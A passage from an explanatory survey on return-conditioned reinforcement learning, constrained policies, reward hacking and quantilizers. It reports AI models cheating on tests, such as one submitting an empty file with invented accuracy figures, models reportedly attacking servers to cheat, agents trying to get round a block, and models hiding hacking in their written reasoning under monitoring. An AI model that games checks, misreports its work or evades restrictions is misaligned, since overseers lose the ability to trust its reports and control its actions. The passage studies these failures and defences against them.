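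Yang and Zhang also used the target return to set HalfCheetah's running speed, since its reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. They couldn't calculate the return for a given speed, because the effort depends on how the body runs. Instead, they tried 40 candidate targets to find the ones for the slowest and fastest speeds, then interpolated between them. On a test that penalises deviations from the requested speed, Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142 and the Decision Transformer −765. With only five candidates, Q-ALIGN DT still averaged −159.

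### Choosing the target

Even when a policy responds to the requested return, the target still has to be sensible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that too low a target can make the agent imitate mediocre trajectories, while too high a target can take the network outside its training data.

The target return is usually the best return in the data, which may come from an episode that started from an unusually easy position. Researchers often request a higher return, although this lowers the score on some datasets. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang and colleagues used a target of 7,200 for the simulated hopper, more than twice an expert's return.

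The target return can also come from a network. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two methods that do this. One takes targets from the value estimates of implicit Q-learning (IQL), and the other uses IQL's asymmetric regression to predict a high return-to-go. A version of the Decision Transformer for many games predicts the distribution of returns and samples a target from it. According to *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025), the sampling gives higher returns more weight, on the assumption that they are more likely to come from an expert.

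*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system LinkedIn uses to decide when to send its members notifications. The usual procedure of subtracting each reward from the target failed there because the system often has to make the next decision before it knows whether the member clicked, and because episodes have no natural end. The network instead predicts several percentiles of the future return from the member's current situation, and an operator chooses which one to request, such as the 80th. In a live test, the new system produced 0.72% more sessions than one based on conservative Q-learning. The test compared two whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the percentiles contributed.

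Percentiles adjust to each situation and are easier to interpret than raw returns, but a requested percentile can still correspond to an impossible return. The LinkedIn system interpolates between the percentiles it has learned. In the courier's roadworks data, 80 trips had a return of 3 and 20 had a return of 7, so the 50th percentile is 3 and the 90th is 7. Interpolating between them gives 5 for the 70th percentile, although no trip had that return.

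### A reward target and a cost limit

Many users want a high reward while limiting something else, such as collisions or time spent speeding, which researchers record as a separate cost. The constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) takes a target for reward and a target for cost. As it acts, it subtracts the reward and cost it collects from their respective targets. The targets are usually the highest reward in the data and the cost limit.

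Suppose each courtyard trip returns 7 and scrapes the wall twice, while each road trip returns 3 with no scrapes. If the owner asks for a return of 7 with no scrapes, each target occurs in the data, but no trip meets both. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound to this case. The relevant coverage is now the share of trips that match both targets, which can be tiny when safe, high-reward trips are rare.

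Training teaches the network to match both the requested return and the requested cost, although the user means the cost as a limit and would accept a lower one. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) varied the cost target in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found that some policies exceeded it, some were far too cautious, and some did both at different targets.

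Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), leaves the trained policy alone and tunes its two targets:

1. Start with a pair of low targets already known to be safe, run the policy and record its average reward and cost.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each result. This is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untried targets from nearby ones and gives a range of uncertainty.
3. Try only pairs whose predicted cost is within the limit even at the top of that range, beginning with those that could reveal more safe pairs.
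4. Once the safe region is mapped well enough, try the safe pairs that could plausibly give the highest reward.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every pair of targets the method tries keeps the average cost within the limit, though individual episodes can still exceed it. The proof assumes that the cost changes smoothly with the targets and that the Gaussian process describes it accurately. Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice.

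Of seven methods tested on nine simulated robot tasks, only PLS stayed within the limit on all nine. The comparison with CDT isolates the choice of targets, because both used the same kind of network with the same settings. On one task where a four-legged body moves in a circle, CDT's cost was 2.23 times the limit. PLS reduced it to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale from the worst to the best recorded trip. On a hopping task, the usual targets were too cautious, and PLS raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83 while staying within the limit. PLS had the advantage of trial runs, which CDT did not use.

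Bai and colleagues instead changed the training. Their method, RCDT, gives more weight to recorded trips with high rewards and low costs, and adds a learned Q-value to encourage reward. It also penalises predicted cost, and the penalty grows whenever that cost rises above a reference level. They tested it on DSRL, a collection of datasets for safe offline learning, with one policy per dataset and three cost limits. In these averages, a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit:

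| Group of tasks | CDT reward | CDT cost | RCDT reward | RCDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (17 robot tasks) | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 robot tasks) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

RCDT still exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT. On RCDT's worst task, the cost was almost 2.5 times the limit. Each task's result is an average over the three limits, so a policy with a cost below 1 may still have exceeded the strictest one.

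### Changing the trade-off in a reward maximiser

A reward maximiser normally handles such a trade-off by subtracting a penalty from the reward. With a penalty of 1 point per scrape, the courtyard is worth 5 points and still beats the road's 3. With a penalty of 3 points, it is worth only 1, so the road is better. An owner who changes their mind about scrapes has to change the penalty and retrain the policy. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, six of the rival methods needed a separate policy for each cost limit.

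A game designer could get opponents of different skill without retraining from scratch by saving weaker versions of a policy during training. Tanaka and colleagues object that the designer would have to run each version to find out how well it plays. A designer who sets skill through target returns would also have to run the policy at each target, unless the returns it achieves closely follow the targets.

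A designer can also give a reward maximiser the cost limit as an input and train it for many limits at once. Wachi and colleagues included one such method, CCAC, in their comparison. It exceeded the limit on five of the nine tasks, while CDT with the usual targets exceeded it on two.

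## What reward maximisers do when the reward is wrong

Reward maximisation makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, including behaviour that scores well only because of a mistake in the reward. Suppose the courier delivers carefully through the courtyard on 999 trips in 1,000, with a return of 7 each time. On the remaining trip it throws the parcel at the door sensor from the near side of the courtyard. This saves two moves, so the return is 9, but the vase in the parcel breaks.

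The damage depends on how strongly training optimises. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of a throw by e^(2/β), where β is the temperature:

| Temperature | Average written return | Parcels that arrive intact |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.00 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 7.01 | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.10 | 94.8% |
| 0.25 | 8.50 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 8.91 | 4% |

With the temperature at 0.5, an owner might reasonably conclude that the reward works. At 0.25, the robot breaks three parcels in four, while the written return keeps rising. This can happen as long as the robot occasionally throws a parcel by chance and the throw scores higher than a delivery, even if the robot doesn't understand the sensor.

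### Why almost any two rewards can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a designer can rule this out. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

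One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a fixed choice for each room. Although this reward leaves out the kitchen, no change in behaviour that raises the score makes the owner worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms more.

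Unhackability is much harder to achieve when policies can choose at random. Suppose the courier's owner values a courtyard delivery at 7, a road delivery at 5 and a robot that stays at the depot at 0. The written reward penalises the road too heavily and scores the same options 7, 1 and 0. The owner's values and the written reward rank the three options in the same order. But a policy that chooses the courtyard or the depot with equal probability averages 3.5 under both. Switching from the road to this random policy raises the score from 1 to 3.5 and lowers the value to the owner from 5 to 3.5.

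A policy's expected return is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, and added up. It is linear in these visit counts, so mixing two policies with the coin toss gives a weighted average of their returns. If two rewards put policies in the same order but differ in the relative spacing of their returns, some mixture will rank differently under the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies identically. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not remove the problem.

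The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but not that training will make it. A reward maximiser would not settle on the coin toss, because always taking the courtyard scores higher. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

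In an early controlled study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and measured the results with a separate "true" reward. They varied the strength of optimisation by changing the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

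In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The policy controls a few cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is based on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

For example, if one car merges and all ten cars then travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If that car stops and the other nine travel at 25, the average is 22.5. The proxy reward, average speed, goes up although the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. Pan and colleagues found that the switch from merging to stopping came suddenly as the networks grew, so results from smaller networks did little to predict it.

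The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and for four of these the fall was sudden. The five were one of the four proxies that gave the right considerations the wrong weights, three of the four that measured a different quantity, and the one that monitored only part of the road. These numbers are too small to establish a rule, but they suggest that getting the weights slightly wrong is often less dangerous than measuring the wrong thing.

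Longer training had a similar effect. In Riverraid, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. A strong correlation between the two did not prevent hacking. In most of the tasks, they remained positively correlated even under the policies that hacked.

The count of five depends on whose intentions the true reward represents. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised saving money.

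### Cheating by language models

A coding agent has many more ways to exploit its reward, because it can often read or change the files the checker uses. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether rewarding such exploits teaches a model to cheat. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with exploitable checkers. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks and only slightly on another.

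*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests models on tasks that they can complete honestly but where cheating is easier. Cheating rates across thirteen models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, but its later training relied mainly on supervised learning, and it cheated 0.6% of the time. This fits the view that reward training encourages hacking, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

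In one task, R1-Zero had to build, train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the finished model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission in the time available. Across all models, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification of this kind.

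Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model that scored 0% could still have a true rate of a few per cent. Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

Newer models cheat too. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five of them 475 cybersecurity test runs each, without prompting them to cheat. The Decoder reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link between cheating and capability. When the institute asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

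Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested using the same software.

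*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects further cases. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

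These rates are not comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. They also come from tests during which the models were not being trained, so they show how often models cheat but not whether the models learned to cheat from a faulty reward. Khursheed and colleagues provide better evidence of the cause, because they measured the same model before and after training.

### Whether hacking spreads to other misconduct

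*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that a model that learns to cheat on one kind of coding task can then cheat on another. It is less clear whether the model becomes dishonest or harmful in other ways.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming problems with three known exploits. In one set of runs, they described the exploits to the models and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use the exploits under most of the training settings.

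In another set, they taught the models about the exploits through synthetic documents before reward training. One version of Olmo 7B, a small open model, then misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. Its average misconduct rate across all the tests was 12.8%, and its rate on one of them was only 2.5%. A comparison model that had the same training without working exploits also became more likely to misbehave, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

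Khursheed and colleagues found smaller effects. After training on exploitable tasks, their models took harmful actions slightly more often in tests of autonomous agents. One model also lied more, but training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks increased lying as well. The rate of serious misconduct on unrelated questions stayed close to zero. In the evidence so far, cheating spreads readily to similar tasks, but how much it spreads to other misconduct varies greatly with the model and the test.

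### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In reward hacking, the written reward stays high while the outcome gets worse. In goal misgeneralisation, the written reward is correct, but the policy pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, so the reward falls along with the outcome. A designer who can still measure the reward after training will therefore notice goal misgeneralisation.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided monsters and pits, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

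As in the courier's corridor, reaching the coin and running to the right-hand end always earned the same return in training, so the network learned whichever was easier. More training on the same kind of levels would not have changed this.

Correcting the reward would not have helped either, because it was already given only for reaching the coin. When Langosco and colleagues instead moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. But the designer has to know what to vary. A designer can easily see that the coin is always at the end of the level, but would find it much harder to list everything that always accompanies a good answer from a language model.

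### Better rewards and doubtful ones

Designers can reduce reward hacking by closing the loopholes they find. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to search a large log file but instead found and copied a hidden file containing the answers. When Thaman made that file inaccessible, the model searched the log as intended. Such changes cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 88% of its original rate, without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

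This works only for loopholes that someone has found, and an agent may look for others. Rogero describes how the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain uses of the code-sharing site GitHub, and their agents then tried to get round the block with other commands.

When a network supplies the reward, designers can train a larger network on more data. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a chatbot with a small reward network as the proxy and a larger, more reliable one as the true reward. Maximising the small network's score lowered the chatbot's score from the larger network from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not maximise the larger network's score, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit that network too.

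Another approach is to give less weight to uncertain rewards. Suppose three reward networks all score a careful courtyard trip at 7 but score a throw at 12, 9 and 3. The throw has the higher average, 8 to 7. If the designer subtracts the standard deviation of the three scores from their average, the throw falls to 3.4 and the careful trip stays at 7.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces a reward's influence as disagreement grows among value networks or among human raters. Conservative Q-learning instead penalises actions that are rare in the data. Singha's method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, but the human raters were simulated. The method also relies on disagreement being large when the reward is badly wrong. If every rater sees a robot's route but not the vase it broke, they may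 all give the same wrong score.

### Limits on departure from a base policy

A designer can also keep the trained policy close to a base policy whose behaviour is already acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can protect the true reward, assuming that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The correlation may not hold for other states and actions.

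They compare the two policies' occupancies, meaning the share of time that each policy spends taking each action in each state. If χ² is the chi-squared divergence between these occupancies, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

Both gains are changes in average reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy.

To see why this holds, we can scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

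For example, if the correlation r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the error can account for a proxy gain of at most 0.3. If the proxy reward rises by 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If r were 0.5, the error could account for a gain of 0.43, so a proxy gain of 0.4 would not guarantee any rise in the true reward.

The result therefore guarantees an improvement only when the right-hand side is above zero, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that one cannot guarantee this in general. The designer also needs a good estimate of the correlation, which requires judging the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. The new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does. Any improvement is relative to the base policy, which may be poor.

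Unlike the usual KL penalty on a language model's actions, this limit uses chi-squared divergence, which restricts rare behaviour, such as throwing the parcel, more tightly. It also applies to occupancy, which captures how small changes in action add up. Suppose a robot slips off a path into a ditch once in 1,000 steps under the base policy and once in 100 under the new one. The two policies choose almost the same actions at each step, but the chance of a slip within 100 steps is 10% under the base policy and 63% under the new one. A robot that can't climb out spends the rest of its time in the ditch. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limits on action probabilities alone cannot, in general, give a guarantee like theirs.

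They estimate the divergence by training another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. They tested the method on three simulations from Pan and colleagues' study, the chatbot, and a grid world in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato plant appear watered. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
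|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Maximising the proxy without a limit did worse than the base policy every time. The chi-squared limit on occupancy prevented this in all five tasks. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The table gives each method's result at its best setting, which a designer could not identify without measuring the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared occupancy limit worked well over a wider range of settings.

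### Defences tested on language models

The chatbot experiment doesn't test the difference between limiting actions and limiting occupancy. A chatbot that writes a single reply has no environment that can drift into unfamiliar states, so the two limits are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the limits to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but did not test any.

Golechha and colleagues tested the ordinary KL penalty on open models of up to 120 billion parameters. Most penalties they tried did not stop the models from hacking. With the largest penalty, models more often used an exploit while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A penalty can therefore make hacking harder to detect without preventing it, although a stronger one might have worked.

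Before the reward training, Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b a written set of principles, including never to game an evaluation. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded it for following the principles in conversation. It did cheat less on simple written tasks, about half as often as a model that hadn't been taught the principles. But other models used as monitors caught fewer of its cheating attempts on one set of coding tasks.

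Developers can also penalise cheating when they detect it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, along with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole. But penalties depend on the detector. Rogero warns that if developers include a monitor of the model's written reasoning in the reward, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep hacking.

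## What return-conditioned policies do when the reward is wrong

In the courier data with one throw in 1,000 trips, the 999 careful deliveries each have a return of 7 and the throw has a return of 9. A return-conditioned policy that fits these data exactly never throws a parcel if the owner asks for 7, and throws every parcel if the owner asks for 9. Designers usually ask for the highest return in the data, which here is 9.

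Chen and colleagues gave a similar warning when they introduced the Decision Transformer. The model conditions its actions on desired returns, so someone who designed the rewards with bad intentions could make it behave in unintended ways. In practice, though, trained networks often respond only weakly to the requested return, which might also make them less sensitive to a wrong reward.

### Training on meaningless rewards

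Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies to find out how much offline learners depend on the reward. They replaced the true rewards in recorded data with zeros, their negatives, or random numbers between 0 and 1. They trained five methods on each version and scored the policies by the true reward. The methods were the Decision Transformer, conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL), and two value-based methods, ATAC and PSPI, whose pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour has theoretical guarantees.

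Li and colleagues used 15 datasets of simulated bodies and 15 robot-arm tasks. They asked the Decision Transformer for a return drawn from the top tenth of the data, as measured by whichever reward it had trained on. With negated rewards, this amounts to asking for the worst behaviour in the data. These are the average scores for the simulated bodies, where 100 is expert performance:

| Method | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
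|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 62.5 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| ATAC | 71.0 | 62.8 | 61.4 | 57.0 |
| PSPI | 72.0 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 56.5 |
| IQL | 65.6 | 44.4 | 42.6 | 38.8 |
| CQL | 67.6 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 36.6 |

The averages exclude one of the 15 datasets, expert data for HalfCheetah, on which every method did well regardless of the reward. Plain copying averaged 49.7 on the other 14.

The Decision Transformer's average changed by less than 2 points. The negated rewards are the most revealing test. On HalfCheetah data that mix mediocre and expert runs, the Decision Transformer scored 78.8 with the true reward and 78.3 with the negated one, even though in the second case it was asked for the return of the worst runs. A network that achieved the requested return would have scored below the data's average of 64.4. The random rewards are a weaker test for the hopping and walking bodies,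 because longer runs collect more random reward and were usually better under the true reward too.

The robot-arm results were similar. The Decision Transformer opened a door on every attempt under all four rewards, even though failed attempts generally had the highest returns under the negated reward. But it inserted a peg at most 7% of the time under any reward, while plain copying succeeded 58% of the time.

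### Why pessimistic learners also coped

ATAC and PSPI are designed to maximise reward, yet they beat behaviour cloning on average under every wrong reward. On one hopping dataset, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward and between 91.5 and 94.0 with the wrong rewards.

This happens because pessimism penalises actions whose consequences the data do not show. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it has while staying, over the long run, within the situations in the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. If every way of staying within the data is good, the reward has little effect on how well the learner behaves.

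Suppose the courier's operator presses an emergency stop whenever the robot heads for the stairs, and the recording ends there. All other recordings end with a delivery. If every reward is zero, a pessimistic learner heavily penalises whatever follows the emergency stop and values a completed delivery at 0, so it avoids the stairs although no reward penalises them. With negated rewards it still avoids the stairs, but the courtyard is now worth −7 and the road −5, so it takes the road, which is slower.

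Exact return conditioning would do no better here. With zero rewards, every trip has the same label, so the policy copies the recorded behaviour, including any moves towards the stairs. With negated rewards, the highest label on a completed delivery is −5, so asking for it selects the road. The Decision Transformer's insensitivity therefore depends on how little the trained network uses the label, not on the method itself.

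In the hopping and walking tasks, an episode ends when the body falls, so longer recordings tend to show better behaviour. Li and colleagues call such data positively biased. They describe offline learning as "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have this bias. Their proof also assumes that the data cover what the best policy would do.

The robustness disappeared without the bias. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length is unrelated to quality. On the HalfCheetah mixture of mediocre and expert episodes, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to 41.0 with the negated one. It also fell from 101.5 to 48.1 on hopping data from many different controllers, which contain many ways to stay upright. The Decision Transformer was also sensitive to the reward on the hopping data, scoring 84.0 with the true reward and between 60.7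 and 68.8 with the wrong ones. Varied data give a learner more behaviours to choose from, which can help when the reward is good but hurt when it is wrong.

Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison between methods. When the researchers used wrong rewards, they also removed the recorded falls from the hopping and walking data. Removing the falls while keeping the true reward lowered CQL's average on those ten datasets from 73.5 to 21.1, about the same as its 22.2 with zero rewards. Much of CQL's apparent sensitivity to the reward may therefore come from the missing falls, and the same applies to IQL. The researchers also chose the value methods' settings separately for each dataset and reward by measuring true performance, but did not tune the Decision Transformer this way. A designer with only the wrong reward could not do this tuning, so the results for ATAC and PSPI are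 optimistic.

Pessimism during offline training also may not protect a policy from reward hacking when it later trains online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tested this on reasoning models that first learned from recorded preferences and then trained online against a reward network. Damage from reward hacking rose from 31.1 with the least pessimistic offline training to 145.8 with the most pessimistic. The paper proposes that pessimistic training made the models' responses less varied and moved them away from those the reward network had learned to judge, leaving more errors to exploit.

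### What an ignored reward costs

A policy that barely responds to the reward is safer when the reward is wrong, but it also gains less from a correct one. With the true reward, the Decision Transformer had the lowest average of the five methods. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, it scored 78.8, while IQL scored 94.8.

A policy's owner can check whether its good performance depends on the reward by retraining it on zero or negated rewards. If the score doesn't change, the performance came from the data and the learning method. Li and colleagues recommend this test for benchmarks, since a method may do well on them without using the reward.

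Bad habits in the data are also harder to correct when a policy ignores the reward. If every operator drove the courier across a flower bed, a policy that stays within the data would keep doing so even after a penalty was added. Li and colleagues give the more serious example of social biases, which may persist even if the data is relabelled with a different reward.

The designer can instead change the data. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets for simulated robots and trained ATAC on the rest, without telling it about safety costs. Its average safety cost stayed within the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. On the tasks that involved moving in a circle, the cost was about three to six times the limit, so filtering the data was not a reliable safeguard.

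Return conditioning may also cope better with noisy data, although the evidence conflicts. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) added random noise to 30% of the recorded steps, testing noise in states, actions and rewards separately. The Decision Transformer held up better than most value-based methods, especially when only a tenth of the trajectories were kept. But *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) found that the Decision Transformer did much worse than a version of IQL designed to resist corruption. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Either way, random noise differs from an exploit, which consistently rewards one kind of bad behaviour.

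### Marks's case for imitating people

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Sam Marks, 2022) makes a broader safety argument for return conditioning. If people never knock over vases in the recorded data, a policy that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if the reward does not penalise it. The policy is also unlikely to hack the reward in ways that no one in the data has tried. Marks notes that other kinds of imitation learning share this advantage.

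The argument holds only if people can demonstrate the task safely, even if not very well. Marks thinks this is plausible for running a kitchen but less so for managing a power grid. A network may also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and some bad behaviour may differ only slightly from good behaviour. Marks presents the safety claims as suggestive and worth testing.

A policy that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore considers policies that keep learning from their own attempts, like the Online Decision Transformer. Once such a policy discovers an exploit, the exploit enters its training data, and the policy's later behaviour depends on the target. With a fixed target return, the policy resembles a satisficer, an agent that seeks a good enough result. Marks prefers a percentile of past returns, such as the top 5%, and is most worried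 about weighting trajectories by e^return.

Suppose 9,999 episodes have the same return and one exploit scores 10 points more. Exponential weighting multiplies the exploit's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so one round raises its share from 0.01% to 69%.

### Quantilizers

The percentile option is a version of the quantilizer, which *When to use quantilization* describes as a 2015 proposal for limiting specification gaming. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantilizer as ranking demonstrations by the written reward and picking at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates all the demonstrations, and as q approaches 0 it chooses only the highest-scoring one.

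A quantilizer with fraction q cannot make any behaviour more than 1/q times as common as it was in the demonstrations, so if q is 5%, the limit is a factor of 20. The same factor limits the average harm that the written reward leaves out. Suppose one demonstration in 10,000 breaks a vase worth 1,000 points to the owner. The average unrecorded harm in the demonstrations is 0.1 points per episode, so a 5% quantilizer causes at most 2 points per episode on average.

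This guarantee fails if the written reward can also leave out unlimited benefits. For example, demonstrators may break vases but also repair leaking pipes, so the unrecorded effects balance out on average. The top 5% of demonstrations by written reward may include the broken vases but not the repairs. Carey proves that in this case only imitating all the demonstrations has a guarantee.

The limit also applies to whole episodes. If a policy instead selected each action separately from the top 5%, a particular sequence of three actions could become 20³, or 8,000, times as common.

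### Gwern's objections

Marks expected a new exploit to spread slowly, because it would at first be unusual behaviour for the policy. People would therefore have time to notice it and give negative feedback. In the comments on the post, the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that a capable network learns a model of its environment, so one example of an exploit could change its behaviour immediately.

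Gwern described a task whose returns had averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so the 95th percentile was about 125. If an exploit then produces a return of 10,000 in one episode, that episode is evidence that much higher returns are possible. Gwern argued that the network's estimate of the 95th percentile would rise sharply and that it would start using the exploit at once.

Marks replied that a program, not the network, calculates the percentile from stored episodes, and that one extreme result among 10,000 hardly changes it. Marks also pointed out that 499 of the top 500 episodes would still show ordinary behaviour. A policy that always used the exploit would predict those episodes badly, so training would discourage it.

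Gwern also objected that even with a moderate target, an agent might use an exploit to take control of its score and then stop at exactly the requested return, because this is more reliable than playing normally. Marks answered that a return-conditioned policy learns to behave as in past episodes that got the requested return, rather than searching for the surest way to get it.

Marks is right about what the training procedure rewards. With exact imitation, one exploit among 500 selected episodes gets a probability of 0.2%. But a real network only approximates exact imitation, and the argument does not rule out that a large network would generalise from one example in the way Gwern describes. Even exact imitation can spread an exploit quickly if the policy trains for several rounds.

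### One exploit in 10,000 episodes

Suppose one of 10,000 episodes contains an exploit, and episodes with the exploit always outscore those without it. In each round, the policy imitates the top 5% of episodes (500) and then produces 10,000 new episodes that replace the old data. We assume the imitation is exact.

After the first round, the exploit makes up 1 in 500 episodes, or 20 of the new 10,000. All 20 are in the next top 500, so its share becomes 20/500, or 4%. Each round multiplies the share by 20 until it reaches 100%. If the exploit breaks the 1,000-point vase, the results are:

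| After round | Episodes with the exploit | Average harm per episode | Chance that a sample of 100 episodes includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2 | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 40 | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 800 | About 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

This supports Marks's claim that the exploit need not take over at once. Someone who checks 100 random episodes after every round will almost certainly have seen the exploit by the end of the second round, when it appears in 4% of episodes. But they have to recognise it as an exploit and stop the training before the next round, which raises its share to 80%. Gwern's concern about speed is therefore justified even if the network never makes a sudden leap.

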